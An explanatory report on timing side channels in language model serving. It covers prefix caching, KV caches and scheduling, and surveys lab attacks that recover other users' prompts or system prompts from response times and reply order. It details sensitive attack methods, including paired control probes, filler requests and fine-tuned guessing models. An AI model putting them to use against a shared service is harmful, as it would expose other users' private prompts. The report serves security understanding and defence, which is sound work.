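# Timing and Request-Sequence Attacks on Language Model Services

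## How a language model service handles requests

Timing and request-sequence attacks let someone learn about or interfere with other people's use of a language model without breaking into any system. A language model service runs a model on shared hardware and answers customers' requests over a network. How long an answer takes depends on the length of the request, what the service has recently processed, and how many other customers are sending requests at that moment. Someone who measures the delay can therefore partly infer facts that the reply does not contain. Security researchers call this a side channel, meaning a leak of information through how a system behaves, such as its speed, rather than through its output.

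The problem is much older than language models. In 1996 the cryptographer Paul Kocher showed that the time a computer takes to perform secret-key operations can reveal the key. The Spectre attacks of 2018 read secret memory by timing processor caches. *The Early Bird Catches the Leak* (Song, Pang and colleagues, 2024), one of the first studies of the leak in language model services, cites two later processor attacks, NetSpectre and NetCAT, as work that dealt with the noise in measuring small delays across a network.

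### From the user's device to the last token

Suppose someone types a question into a chatbot on a phone. The app puts the developer's standing instructions (the system prompt) and any earlier messages before the question, then sends all the text over an encrypted connection. The text may go directly to the company that runs the model, or it may go through a gateway. A gateway is a service that forwards its customers' requests to model providers, often under its own account. When the text reaches the provider, software splits it into tokens, the words or parts of words that a language model reads and writes. The request then waits in a queue for a place on the graphics processors (GPUs) that run the model.

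A language model answers a request in two stages. In prefill, it processes the whole prompt in parallel and produces the first token of the reply. In decode, it generates the rest one token at a time, since each new token depends on the one before it, until it produces a stop token or the reply reaches a length limit. Prefill keeps a GPU's arithmetic units busy, whereas a decode step has to fetch the model's weights from memory to produce a single token, which leaves most of the arithmetic capacity idle. In *Taming Throughput-Latency Tradeoff in LLM Inference with Sarathi-Serve*, Agrawal, Kedia and colleagues (2024) found that on Mistral-7B, a small open model, the main matrix operations for one decode token took nearly as long as those for 128 prefill tokens.

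Most chatbots stream their replies: the service sends tokens out as the model generates them, so the user can start reading while the rest is still on its way. Without streaming, the service holds the reply back until it is complete. Streaming makes two delays visible. Time to first token is the delay between sending a request and receiving the first token of the reply, and it mostly reflects the queue and prefill. Inter-token latency is the delay between one token and the next, and mostly reflects the pace of decode. Yan and Zhang (2026), in *Mirage*, put the two together for a reply of N tokens:

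total delay = time to first token + ITL₂ + ITL₃ + … + ITL_N

where ITLᵢ is the gap before token i. A 200-token reply with a half-second wait and 20 milliseconds between tokens takes 0.5 + 199 × 0.02, or about 4.5 seconds. With streaming, the recipient can record nearly every term of that sum; without it, only the total. The match between tokens and arrivals is not perfect, because a service may put several tokens in one chunk, and because of speculative decoding, a shortcut that can yield several tokens in one step.

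Researchers measure time to first token from different starting points. Agrawal and colleagues start when a request reaches the serving system, while Song and colleagues start when the user submits it. An outsider can measure only the second interval, which includes a variable network delay.

### The KV cache

Decode would be far slower if the model had to reprocess the entire text for every new token. It avoids this by storing intermediate results. In each layer of the model, every token gets three vectors, a query, a key and a value. Kwon, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Efficient Memory Management for Large Language Model Serving with PagedAttention*, give the standard formula for the layer's output at position i, which is a weighted average of the values up to that position:

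oᵢ = aᵢ₁v₁ + aᵢ₂v₂ + … + aᵢᵢvᵢ

The model computes the weight aᵢⱼ by comparing the query at position i with the key at position j. The keys and values of earlier tokens do not change once computed, so the service stores them in GPU memory in the KV cache. Each decode step then computes vectors only for the new token and reads the earlier keys and values from the cache.

The formula also explains the restriction on reusing the cache. Because the sum stops at i, later text doesn't affect a token's stored results. Earlier text does, because each layer's output is the next layer's input, so from the second layer on, a token's key and value depend on every token before it. The word "clause", for example, has different keys and values after different opening sentences. Stored results are therefore valid for a second prompt only up to the first token where the two prompts differ.

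The cache is also large. Kwon and colleagues calculate that for OPT-13B, an open model from 2022, it takes 800 kilobytes per token, or up to 1.6 gigabytes for one request of 2,048 tokens. A GPU of that generation could hold only a few tens of such requests even if all its memory went to the cache, so customers compete for memory.

### Prefix caching, with an example

Many services keep the stored results for a while after a request finishes and reuse them when a new prompt begins with exactly the same tokens as an earlier one. This is called prefix caching, though providers call it prompt caching. A request that can reuse stored results is a cache hit, and one that cannot is a cache miss. On a hit, the model skips prefill for the matching part of the prompt, so the first token arrives sooner.

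vLLM's *Automatic Prefix Caching*, a design document for a widely used open-source serving program, shows how the matching works. The program divides the cache into blocks of a fixed number of tokens and gives each block a hash, a short fingerprint, which it computes from the tokens in the block together with the hash of the block before. A block's fingerprint thus depends on everything that precedes it. Take blocks of four tokens, pretend that every word is one token, and send three prompts in this order to a service with an empty cache:

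| Prompt | Block 1 | Block 2 | Block 3 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | translate the following letter | into plain modern french | dear marie thank you | Miss: nothing stored yet |
| B | translate the following letter | into plain modern french | dear paul i regret | Hit on blocks 1 and 2 |
| C | rewrite the following letter | into plain modern french | dear marie thank you | Miss |

Prompt B reuses eight tokens and needs prefill for the last four. It can't reuse the result for "dear", which also matches, because vLLM stores and matches only whole blocks. Prompt C differs from A in a single word but reuses nothing, because the stored results for "into plain modern french" came from a text that began with "translate", and the model would compute different ones after "rewrite". If the changed word had been at the end, C would have matched for two blocks.

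Someone who wants to know what another person has sent can use the difference between B and C, because a fast first token confirms that the beginning of a guess is right. The gap can be easy to see. *Governing the KV Cache* (Addagada, 2026) measured 32.8 milliseconds for a hit and 149.6 for a miss on a prefix of 2,119 tokens.

Commercial services match prefixes more coarsely than this. OpenAI's guide to prompt caching gives a minimum of 1,024 tokens for recent models, and Anthropic's *Prompt caching* gives minimums between 512 and 4,096 tokens, depending on the model. Both companies also store and look up prefixes only at certain boundaries, such as the end of a message. In OpenAI's example, a second request that keeps all the old text but adds more to the same user message gets no cache hit through that message unless the developer has marked the boundary. A guesser has much shorter stretches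 to get right against vLLM, whose default blocks are 16 tokens long.

Stored results also expire. Anthropic keeps them for at least five minutes by default, and each reuse restarts the clock; customers can pay for an hour. For its recent models, OpenAI keeps them for at least 30 minutes, or at least 12 hours at a higher price. The results are stored on individual machines, so a request to OpenAI benefits only if it reaches a machine that holds a matching entry, which depends partly on load. A miss is therefore weak evidence that the other person never sent the text, because the entry may have expired or the probe may have reached a machine without it. A hit is stronger evidence that they did send it, provided the prober can rule out having stored the entry with an earlier probe.

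A customer can often detect a cache hit without timing the response, because both companies charge less for cached tokens and report their number with each response. OpenAI's guide calls the resulting risk "cache-hit probing", which means submitting candidate prompts and watching for hits to learn whether matching content has passed through before. Some applications also keep a semantic cache, which stores finished replies and returns one when a new question is close enough in meaning. The first-token rule does not apply to a semantic cache, and an approximate guess can be enough to get a hit.

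### Continuous batching and the scheduler

A decode step spends most of its time fetching the model's weights, so serving one request at a time would waste the hardware. Services therefore run many requests together in a batch, and each fetch of the weights serves all of them. Older systems ran each batch until its last request had finished, so new requests had to wait for the longest reply. Continuous batching updates the batch after every step. *An Approximate Queueing Model of LLM Inference Serving for SLO-Driven Autoscaling* (2026) describes how a request with a completed reply leaves between steps, and a waiting request can enter and start its prefill in the next step.

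A program called the scheduler chooses which requests to process in each step. *Lightweight Scheduling Policies for Continuously Batched LLM Serving Across GPU Architectures* (2026) examines a design in which the scheduler ranks all active requests at each decode step and picks as many as the batch allows. It can measure a prompt's length on arrival, but it usually has to rank requests without information about how long the replies will be. A policy that favours short jobs lowers the average delay but makes long or low-priority requests wait.

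All requests in a batch move forward together, and none gets its next token until the step ends. Larger batches and longer texts make each step slower, so one customer's reply can slow down because other customers have sent more or longer requests. Agrawal and colleagues found a severe case in the version of vLLM they tested, which started the prefill of new prompts as soon as memory allowed and paused the replies already under way. A long prompt can take a long time to prefill, so users could see their replies freeze partway through. With Yi-34B, a mid-sized open model, on two GPUs, some of these stalls lasted several seconds.

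Their remedy was to split a long prompt into chunks and process one chunk per step alongside everyone's ongoing decode. This limits how long a step takes, almost regardless of the new prompt's length. Another approach runs prefill and decode on separate machines, one of the two layouts that *Prefill-Decode Aggregation or Disaggregation* (2025) aims to combine. Both approaches reduce the interference, but customers still share queues, decode steps and memory. Kwon and colleagues note that when replies outgrow the cache space, the system has to delete some requests' stored results or move them out of GPU memory, which delays those requests.

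All this is noise to someone trying to detect cache hits, because a slow first token may mean either a cache miss or a busy service. Repeating the measurement helps but takes more requests.

### Conversations, sessions and rate limits

The model behind a chatbot usually retains nothing between turns, so the customer's software sends the full conversation again with each new message. Anthropic's *Using the Messages API* describes this interface as stateless, and OpenAI's *conversation state* describes the same default. Agents, programs in which a model works through a task by calling tools such as a file editor, resend the conversation dozens of times. Anthropic's *prompt caching* guide for Claude Code, its coding agent, explains that the agent resends the system prompt, the project context and every earlier message and tool result each time.

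Each request in a conversation begins with the whole of the previous request, which is ideal for prefix caching. On the third turn, the service can read everything through the second question from the cache and only has to prefill the second answer and the third question. If the user returns after the cache entry has expired, the service has to prefill the whole history again, so the user waits longer and pays more.

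Both companies can also store the conversation on their own servers, so the customer uploads only the new messages. Anthropic's version, message threads, is in beta, and a thread expires five minutes after its last request. When a customer links each OpenAI request to the previous response, OpenAI still bills for all the earlier input. In this report, a session is any series of requests that the service treats as one conversation or task, whoever stores the history. Keeping a session going does not guarantee faster responses, and OpenAI warns that it does not guarantee a cache hit.

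A rate limit caps the requests or tokens an account may use in a given time. Anthropic's *Rate limits* describes separate per-minute limits for requests, input tokens and output tokens. The standard limits for Claude Opus 5.5 range from 4,000 to 13,000 requests a minute, depending on the customer's tier. The service enforces its limits with a token bucket, an allowance that each request reduces and that refills continuously up to a maximum. The tokens in the bucket are permits, not pieces of text. Short bursts can fail even when they stay under the per-minute limit, because the service may enforce 60 requests a minute as one per second.

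Anthropic and OpenAI apply these limits to an organisation, or to a project or workspace within it, and not to each user of the customer's app. An app developer who wants to stop one user from sending thousands of probes therefore has to count that user's requests separately. Anthropic's standard limits exclude tokens read from the cache, so with an 80 percent hit rate, a limit of 2 million input tokens a minute allows 10 million in total, while OpenAI counts cached tokens in full.

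### Three positions for an attacker

Tenants are customers who share a serving system. A tenant can send probes, which are requests meant to test how the service responds rather than to obtain an answer. In Yan and Zhang's model of the attack, a malicious tenant can open several accounts, choose and repeat prompts, send them simultaneously or at chosen times, and flood the cache with irrelevant text to push old entries out. The attacker can observe the timing of their own replies, including the wait for the first token and the gaps after it, but cannot see other tenants' prompts, stored keys and values, or delays. The attacker learns about a victim only through what the two share, chiefly the cache that the victim's request has filled.

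Whether an attacker and a victim share resources such as a prompt cache depends on how the provider separates its customers. Song and colleagues distinguish two settings. In the first, both are direct customers of the same provider, and the attacker tries to obtain the system prompt of the victim's application. OpenAI and Anthropic state that different organisations never share a prompt cache, which blocks attacks through the cache in this setting. In the second, both use the same application, and its developer sends everyone's requests to the provider under a single key. The provider treats them as one customer, so separating organisations does not protect one user from the other. OpenAI advises such developers to give each user a distinct cache key, a form of cache namespace, which is a label that limits reuse to requests carrying the same label.

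A network observer can record encrypted traffic between a user and a service but cannot decrypt it. The observer could be the operator of a Wi-Fi network, an internet provider, or a state agency with access to a cable. Encryption hides the words, but not the addresses at either end or the time, direction and approximate size of each packet. When a service streams its reply, the timing of the packets roughly matches the timing of the model's token generation. If the app re-sends the full conversation at each turn, the uploads also grow. Unlike a fellow customer, the observer sees the victim's own traffic, but cannot choose the prompts or repeat an exchange to average out the noise. Because the observer sends no requests, the provider has nothing suspicious to detect, and rate limits have no effect.

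The third attacker is a customer who wants to slow or change the service for others and may have no interest in their secrets. They send ordinary requests in numbers or shapes that fill the queue, lengthen the shared steps or push other people's entries out of the cache. OpenAI says it has rate limits partly because one organisation sending too much "could bog down the API for everyone else". The attacker sees only the delays and error messages on their own requests and has to infer the effect on others from those. OpenAI's interface helps a little by returning different error codes when a customer's traffic has risen too fast and when the model itself is overloaded, but neither code shows whether a particular victim was on the same machine.

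## How much a timing difference can reveal in theory

To read another customer's prompt through a shared cache, an attacker needs a time difference large enough to measure and a guessing method that finishes in a reasonable time. Simple arithmetic gives rough estimates of the time difference and how long the guessing would take, without an experiment.

### The cost of a miss and of a hit

Song and colleagues estimate the time difference from the specifications of the hardware. After a cache miss, the GPU has to compute each token's keys and values, which takes about two arithmetic operations per model parameter. After a hit, it only has to read the stored results from memory:

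miss time = tokens × 2 × parameters ÷ operations per second

hit time = tokens × stored bytes per token ÷ bytes read per second

Their example GPU, Nvidia's A100, performs up to 312 trillion operations and reads about 1.5 trillion bytes a second. Take an illustrative model with 8 billion parameters that stores 524 kilobytes per token, as their own 7-billion-parameter example does. The formulas then give these times:

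| Matching tokens | Time on a miss | Time on a hit | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 51 microseconds | 0.35 microseconds | 51 microseconds |
| 16 | 0.82 milliseconds | 0.006 milliseconds | 0.81 milliseconds |
| 1,024 | 52.5 milliseconds | 0.4 milliseconds | 52 milliseconds |
| 5,000 | 256 milliseconds | 1.7 milliseconds | 255 milliseconds |

A user might notice the quarter of a second saved on 5,000 tokens, but the 51 microseconds saved on one token is small compared with the normal variation in internet delay.

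The formulas predict the gap between hit and miss times fairly well. For a 7-billion-parameter model and a prefix of 2,119 tokens, they predict a gap of about 94 milliseconds, and the times Addagada measured on an A100 differ by 117. The measured gap is larger partly because the GPU reached only 69 percent of its theoretical speed. The formulas are much less accurate for the hit time alone, predicting less than a millisecond where Addagada measured 32.8. Yan and Zhang use a more realistic model of the miss time, a + bL, where L is the length of the prompt, b is the time per token and a is a fixed time for tasks such as scheduling and starting work on the GPU. Hits and misses both include the fixed time, so it largely cancels out of the difference.

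*CacheSolidarity* (Pennas, Papaioannou and colleagues, 2026) compared the timing of hits and misses on models with 0.5 to 70 billion parameters. As the formulas predict, the gap grew with the length of the shared prefix and the size of the model, and shrank on a faster GPU. It was negligible with the smallest model. The paper also tested the effect of load, which the formulas leave out. At higher request rates, hits and misses became nearly indistinguishable because waiting in queues and batches outweighed the saved computation. These measurements suggest that concurrent requests narrow the gap, whereas Song and colleagues had expected them to widen it. An attacker would presumably do better at quiet hours.

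The one-token figure is the least certain in the table because it assumes a fully busy GPU. When the GPU has only a few new tokens to process, its arithmetic units are mostly idle, as in decode, so one more token may add very little time. Song and colleagues detected single-token differences on their own server, but the size of the effect has to be measured.

### Guessing one position at a time

Suppose the secret is a phrase of eight words from a list of 2,048, and each word is one token. *KeyPooling* (Sun, Cai and colleagues, 2026) tests its methods on such a list, which cryptocurrency wallets use to build recovery phrases. There are 2,048⁸ = 2⁸⁸ phrases, or about 3 × 10²⁶, far too many to try.

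Prefix matching makes the search much shorter. An attacker who knows the text before the phrase sends that text followed by each word from the list in turn, until a faster reply indicates a longer match. The attacker then adds the matching word to the known text and looks for the second word in the same way. Finding all eight words takes at most 8 × 2,048 = 16,384 guesses, and about half as many on average if all words are equally likely. In general, if position i has Cᵢ candidates, an attacker who can confirm each position separately needs at most C₁ + C₂ + … + Cₙ guesses instead of C₁ × C₂ × … × Cₙ.

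Each accepted word becomes part of the prefix for the next round, so one wrong word invalidates every later round. The correct word must also be on the attacker's list in each round, and the victim's entry must stay in the cache and remain accessible to the attacker until the last round.

The search also depends on the smallest time difference in the table, because the known text is already in the cache and right and wrong guesses differ by only one token's worth of computation. Checking whether someone has submitted a document that the attacker already has is much easier. It takes one request, and the time difference reflects the computation for the whole document. Addagada calls these two goals reconstruction and confirmation, and argues that success rates from different attacks are comparable only if the attackers had the same goal and prior knowledge.

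### The effect of block size

Where a service matches only whole blocks of g tokens, the attacker gets no signal until all g are right and has to search for them together. For n unknown positions with C candidates each, the maximum number of guesses becomes (n ÷ g) × Cᵍ, assuming that the secret starts at a block boundary:

| Tokens per block | Guesses per block | Blocks | Maximum guesses |
|---|---|---|---|
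| 1 | 2,048 | 8 | 16,384 |
| 2 | about 4.2 million | 4 | about 16.8 million |
| 4 | about 1.8 × 10¹³ | 2 | about 3.5 × 10¹³ |
| 8 | about 3 × 10²⁶ | 1 | about 3 × 10²⁶ |

Guessing in steps no longer has an advantage at eight tokens per block. For vLLM's default block size of 16 tokens and a full vocabulary of 152,000, Addagada estimates about 10⁸³ candidates for a single block.

These counts apply only when the attacker knows nothing else in the block. Addagada's counterexample is a company application that puts every customer's request into a fixed template, such as a question about the transactions of a numbered account. The attacker knows the template, so they have to guess only the account number. An eight-digit number has 10⁸ possibilities, or perhaps 10⁴ to 10⁶ once the attacker knows the digits that identify the branch. The attacker can check one particular account with a single request,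 whatever the block size.

The position of the unknown text within the block matters too. Sun and colleagues show that if the attacker has already confirmed L tokens and the block size is g, a correct next token becomes visible when it and the known text after it reach the next block boundary, which is g − (L mod g) tokens away. A secret word at the end of a block is therefore as exposed as with one-token blocks. They checked 192 word positions, supplying the correct earlier words each time. All 192 words were identifiable with one-token reporting, 96 or 97 with two-token steps, and 16 or 17 with eight-token steps.

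Ordinary language is also easier to guess than random words. Song and colleagues simulated an attack in which a language model trained on similar prompts proposed the most likely continuations first. When they raised the block size from one token to four, the share of tokens recovered fell from 91.5 to 49 percent, while the average number of queries per token, counting failures, rose only from 215 to 471. The fall in recovery is the better measure of the protection from larger blocks, because the simulated attacker limited the number of queries by giving up after 80 guesses at a position. The attack still recovered about half the tokens with four-token blocks, although the table would suggest that guessing them is hopeless.

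### Noise and repeated measurement

An attacker can reduce random noise by averaging several measurements. If single measurements have standard deviation σ and their errors are independent, the average of n measurements has standard deviation σ ÷ √n. To reduce that to a third of a time gap Δ, the attacker needs about 9σ² ÷ Δ² measurements. If σ is one millisecond, that means about 3,500 measurements for the one-token gap in the first table, 14 for a block of 16 tokens, and one for a long document. Guesses about larger blocks are therefore easier to check, although the right guess is harder to find.

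Errors in real measurements are partly correlated. Song and colleagues identified 88 percent of hits from a single measurement of one token on a 70-billion-parameter model, and mistook 10 percent of misses for hits. When they took ten measurements and accepted a token only if more than five looked like hits, the detection rate rose to 99 percent and the false positive rate fell to 0.3 percent. If the errors had been independent, the false positive rate would have fallen to about 0.015 percent, so some disturbances probably affected several measurements in a row. At that 0.3 percent rate, testing all 2,047 wrong words at one position would still produce about six false hits.

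Even rare errors add up over a long search. Sun and colleagues examined 46 simulated recoveries that took a median of roughly 38,000 to 46,000 paired requests. Assuming one error per 100,000 comparisons, they calculated an average 22.6 percent chance of accepting at least one wrong word during a recovery.

Repeating a probe can also mislead the attacker, because the service may store the probe itself. If the attacker tests a wrong word, the first reply is slow, correctly indicating a miss, but the service now has that text in its cache. When the attacker sends it again, the reply is fast, and the wrong word appears to be correct. Using a second account doesn't help if the two accounts share the cache. Yan and Zhang had an attacker send a candidate, wait, and send it again. A classifier used to distinguish hits from misses scored 0.50, no better than chance, on a scale where 1 is perfect.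 It scored 0.975 in an idealised version where the attacker's own probes left no trace and the victim's entry stayed in the cache.

The attacker can send unrelated requests to push the probe out of the cache, but this is likely to remove the victim's entry too. That is a minor problem if the target is an application's system prompt, because the attacker can get the prompt stored again by using the application. But another user may never send the same message again. Sun and colleagues instead send matching probes under a second prefix that the victim never used, which helps distinguish the victim's entries from the attacker's. They estimate that these and other checks raise the total from 16,384 guesses to 98,370 requests.

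### A lower bound on the number of probes

The counts so far are upper limits for one method of searching. Yan and Zhang prove a lower limit that applies to any method. Let H be the attacker's uncertainty about the secret, in bits, given the text before it. Let C be the most information that one probe can yield, M the number of possible secrets, and ε the probability of a wrong answer that the attacker will accept. The number of probes k must then satisfy

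k ≥ [H − h(ε) − ε log₂(M − 1)] ÷ C

where h(ε) is the uncertainty, in bits, of a yes-or-no event with probability ε. The proof has two steps. First, k probes cannot yield more than kC bits in total, even if the attacker chooses each one in the light of the earlier replies. Second, a standard result called Fano's inequality limits how uncertain someone can still be about the secret if their answer is right with probability 1 − ε. The probes have to supply the difference between that and H.

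For the phrase of eight random words, H is 88 bits. If a probe reveals only a hit or a miss, C is at most one bit, so an attacker needs at least 88 probes to be certain of the phrase, or at least 79 if being wrong one time in ten is acceptable. But the size of the delay may show how many words matched. A match can cover anywhere from zero to eight words, which gives nine possible outcomes. If so, a probe can yield up to log₂ 9, or about 3.2 bits, and the minimum for certainty falls to 28 probes.

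Yan and Zhang conclude that an attacker must try a massive number of different continuations of the same prefix, and their defence, Mirage, relies on counting them. The theorem alone supports a weaker claim. Its figure of 88 probes is not large, and it is far below 16,384 because it assumes that every probe halves the remaining possibilities. A guess at one word out of 2,048 is nearly always a miss, and the first such guess yields only about 0.006 bits on average. An attacker needs many probes because of how prefix matching works, which the theorem does not model. Mirage also counts distinct continuations instead of the probes counted in the theorem. This substitution is valid as long as the cache stays the same, because repeating a probe can only make the same answer clearer.

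Predictable text weakens the protection further, because H is an average. If half of all users write the same standard sentence after a certain prefix and the other half write eight random words, the average uncertainty is 45 bits, yet a single guess can succeed half the time. Yan and Zhang therefore add a second limit, based on the probability p of the most likely secret. An attacker who can test G candidates succeeds with probability at most G × p. A few guesses are harmless against eight random words, where p is 2⁻⁸⁸, but may be enough to find a common diagnosis or a yes-or-no answer. Sun and colleagues likewise warn that high average unpredictability in ordinary language doesn't guarantee that any particular word is hard to guess.

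The bound offers almost no protection against an attacker who only wants to confirm a guess. Whether a particular contract has passed through the service is at most one bit of information, and one clear probe can reveal it. The bound also doesn't limit an attacker who will accept anyone's secret and tries the most likely continuation of each of a thousand different prefixes.

### What the calculations take for granted

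All of this assumes the victim's entry is still in the cache. Yan and Zhang model removal as a random event with a constant rate λ, so an entry survives for time T with probability e^(−λT). If entries last ten minutes on average, an entry has a 37 percent chance of surviving 600 probes sent one second apart. Slower probing attracts less attention but gives the entry more time to disappear. Real services don't remove entries at a constant rate, though. Many discard the entries that have gone unused longest, so survival depends on how busy the service is and whether anyone uses the entry again.

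The probe also has to reach a machine that holds the entry. Song and colleagues note that some schedulers give priority to requests that match stored prefixes, which saves computation and may also help an attacker's probe reach the victim's entry. How often a probe reaches the entry in a commercial service depends on routing rules that outsiders cannot see. Song and colleagues also assume a stable network in their cost formulas and leave methods for removing internet noise to future work.

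Above all, the attacker and the victim must share a cache. If they do not, C in Yan and Zhang's bound is zero, and the attack fails however many probes the attacker sends.

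## Laboratory recovery of other users' prompts

Researchers first recovered text through these leaks on serving software they ran themselves. One program sent the victim's prompts, and another, with only a customer's access, tried to infer them. The researchers set up the software so that attacker and victim shared a cache. Such experiments can show that an attack works on a particular program and how many requests it takes, but not how often the same conditions occur in commercial services.

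Two of the four main experiments date from 2024. Song and colleagues recovered chatbots' system prompts, and *InputSnatch* (Zheng, Han and colleagues) recovered what patients had typed into a medical form. *I Know What You Asked* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) presented PROMPTPEEK, an attack that uses the order of the replies instead of their speed. *OptiLeak* (Wang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reduced the number of guesses PROMPTPEEK needs.

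| Study | Serving software | Model and hardware | What the attacker knew beforehand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Song and colleagues | SGLang 0.3.0 | Llama 3.1 70B, compressed to 4 bits, on two A100 GPUs | A large collection of similar system prompts |
| Zheng and colleagues | vLLM 0.6.2 | Llama 2 70B on eight A40 GPUs | The form's template and about 16,000 similar records |
| Wu and colleagues | SGLang | Llama 2 13B on one A100 GPU | Nothing about the prompt, its template, or the user's input, depending on the test |
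| Wang and colleagues | SGLang | Qwen2.5 3B | The subject of the questions |

### Recovering a system prompt from response times

Song and colleagues built a chatbot with a secret system prompt and ran it on a server in their local network. The attacker could load the secret prompt into the cache by using the chatbot, and could also send text directly to the underlying model. The attacker then searched for the prompt one token at a time, using a small language model to propose likely continuations. SGLang, an open-source serving program, suits this search because it matches cached prefixes token by token.

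A fixed cut-off between fast and slow replies worked poorly because the server's speed drifted with noise and changes in GPU power. The attacker therefore paired each guess with a control made of the same known text followed by a rare word, which was almost certain to miss. The attacker sent both within a short window and counted the guess as a hit if it was faster than the control by more than a set margin. One margin was enough for prompts of 1 to 200 tokens, since the time saved by one extra matching token hardly depended on prompt length.

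The attacker emptied the cache with unrelated requests so that earlier wrong guesses would not look like hits, then used the chatbot to cache the secret prompt again. Emptying the cache took about five seconds and worked in all 10,000 tests.

With ten measurements per guess, enough to detect 99 percent of hits, the full attack recovered tokens with 89 percent accuracy and needed an average of 111 queries per recovered token. That average equals 5.6 guesses, with each guess and its control measured ten times, so it apparently leaves out the requests that emptied and refilled the cache. It also leaves out tokens the attacker failed to recover. In the simulation of different block sizes, including such tokens nearly doubled the figure for one-token blocks.

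The 89 percent rate is for individual tokens. The attack recovered few whole prompts because it ends at the first token it can't find. If every token had an independent 89 percent chance of recovery, only about one prompt in ten would yield its first 20 tokens (0.89²⁰ ≈ 0.10). The measured results are roughly in line with this. Of 200 target prompts, the best 100 yielded an average of 11.6 tokens and the best 50 an average of 17.9, which is often little more than a sentence describing the assistant's role. The longest recovery, 81 tokens of a travel planner's instructions, took 10,260 queries.

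Song and colleagues attribute most of the failures to the guessing model, which they had trained for only a few hours. A better model would presumably do better. But its training data came from the same collection of synthetic prompts as the targets, and a company's own system prompt may be less similar to anything an attacker can train on.

### Recovering a prompt from the order of replies

Wu and colleagues exploited SGLang's scheduler. Its default policy at the time, longest prefix match, served the waiting request with the longest cached match first, so a correct guess moved ahead of wrong ones in the queue.

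Suppose a user has sent "please check my divorce agreement" and the attacker already knows the first three words. The attacker wants to test "tenancy", "divorce" and "employment" as the fourth. Along with these guesses, the attacker sends several copies of a filler request ending in a word that nobody would use there, such as "giraffe". The first copies start running immediately, so the server stores their text too. The remaining requests wait, and the scheduler sorts them:

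| Place in the queue on arrival | Request | Words already in the cache | Place after sorting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | please check my giraffe | 4 | 1 |
| 2 | please check my tenancy | 3 | 4 |
| 3 | please check my divorce | 4 | 2 |
| 4 | please check my employment | 3 | 5 |
| 5 | please check my giraffe | 4 | 3 |

The reply to "divorce" arrives between the two fillers, and the replies to the other guesses arrive after both. If the user had written something else, all three guesses would have matched three words and come last. The attacker doesn't need to know how long any reply took. A slow connection that delays every reply equally doesn't change their order, but it can hide a difference of half a millisecond. In practice, the attacker needs more fillers than in this example, because the server processes many requests in one batch and the wrong guesses have to fall into a later batch.

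The attack depends on the scheduling policy. A server that processes requests in the order they arrive gives no such signal, although the attacker could still time the replies, as Song and colleagues did.

Wrong guesses stay in the cache here as well, and the attacker uses them to judge whether the victim's prompt is still there. If an old wrong guess no longer counts as a full match when the attacker resends it, the server must have deleted it. The victim's prompt is older, so it has probably been deleted too, and the attacker moves on to another prompt.

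Wu and colleagues report a 95 percent success rate for an attacker with no knowledge of the prompt, but they count partial recoveries as successes. The attacker fully recovered 90 percent of 1,000 simple instructions, 78 percent of 153 prompts that assign the model a role, and 31 percent of 180 fill-in-the-blank prompts from an online marketplace. The marketplace prompts contained odd headings, emojis and typing errors, which the attacker's language model could not predict. When the attacker knew the template and needed only the user's entries, the rate of full recovery rose to between 94 and almost 100 percent in all three collections. For one health prompt, the attacker found the user's gender, age, weight and height in 60 guesses.

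A few tokens accounted for most of the guesses. When the attacker knew the template or the user's input, over 90 percent of tokens took fewer than ten guesses, but the averages ranged from 18 to 132 guesses per token. The first part of "Frankish", in a question about European history, took 4,093 guesses without background knowledge and 24 with some.

These counts can't be compared directly with the 111 queries of the timing attack, because Song and colleagues count every repetition and control, while Wu and colleagues count only guesses, not fillers. In the tests behind their counts, Wu and colleagues sent one guess at a time, and under their own rule for the number of fillers, each guess needed more than thirty. An attacker without background knowledge therefore sent far more requests than the reported averages of 126 to 212 guesses per token.

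### Better guesses about likely text

If a few rare words use up most of the requests, an attacker gains more from a better guessing model than from more precise timing. Wang and colleagues tested this with the reply-order attack. Their attacker knows only the subject of the prompts and no template, as a dishonest employee might know that most questions to a hospital's server are medical.

They trained the guessing model in two stages. In the first, it learned from ordinary questions and answers on the subject. They then looked for words in the training text that this model still ranked far down its list. After "Patient presents", for instance, the word "skin" was only its 478th choice. The second stage trained the model to prefer such words to the confident wrong guesses it would otherwise have made. The table gives the average number of requests per recovered token for the smallest guessing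 model:

| Victim's questions | No extra training | After the first stage | After both stages | Both stages, but on finance questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical exam questions (MedQA) | 42.0 | 26.4 | 21.6 | 51.9 |
| Questions on medical research (PubMedQA) | 628.5 | 220.9 | 208.7 | 966.6 |
| Questions on company finances (FinanceBench) | 240.8 | 20.8 | 19.3 | 19.3 |

The paper's main result is the twelvefold improvement on finance questions. Nearly all of it came from the first stage, standard fine-tuning that any attacker with suitable data could do. The share of attacks on these questions that succeeded within 1,000 requests rose from 2 to 90 percent. The gain was probably this large because financial questions follow regular patterns. On PubMedQA, the share rose only from 3 to 31 percent.

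The last column shows the effect of assuming the wrong subject. A model trained on finance needed 24 to 54 percent more requests to recover medical questions than one with no special training, because it kept guessing financial terms. Training on a different set of medical questions still helped, though less than training on matching ones. Larger guessing models did no better than the smallest, which has 3 billion parameters and takes little compute to run.

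Zheng and colleagues' attack depends much more on a template. The victim fills in a medical form with six fields: age, gender, disease history, symptoms, duration and main complaint. The application inserts the answers into a fixed prompt that the attacker knows. vLLM's 16-token blocks prevent the attacker from searching one token at a time, so the attacker guesses a whole field at a time. Filler text pads the two longest fields to a standard length, which makes it easier to tell where the next field starts.

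The response time then indicates how much of the form matched. For a prompt of n tokens of which k are in the cache, the researchers model the time as proportional to (n − k) × n. After 600 sample measurements, the attacker could infer the exact number of matching blocks in about 87 percent of cases and was nearly always right about which fields matched. The attacker tries every age and gender first. The matching age and gender narrow the list of likely diseases, and the disease narrows the list of likely symptoms.

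The researchers tested the attack without limits and then with three realistic limits: five minutes, 5,000 requests a minute, and a cache that holds 250,000 tokens. Under these limits, the best method found the disease in 62 percent of cases. A different method recovered complete forms most often, in 12.5 percent of cases. Even guessing at random from the example records found the disease in 45.5 percent of cases, so much of the attack's success comes from knowing the template and the usual answers. Without limits, the best method recovered 49 percent of complete forms, but it took an average of half a million attempts and nearly 22 hours.

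A fine-tuned language model worked very well for Wang and colleagues but recovered nothing within these limits. This is probably because the reply-order attack confirms each token before the next guess, whereas here the model had to produce the exact wording of a whole field. It generated too many variants.

### Semantic caches

A semantic cache converts each question into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and compares embeddings to judge whether a new question is close enough in meaning to an old one to reuse its answer. For example, "Recommend a comedy film" can get the answer to "which funny film should I watch?"

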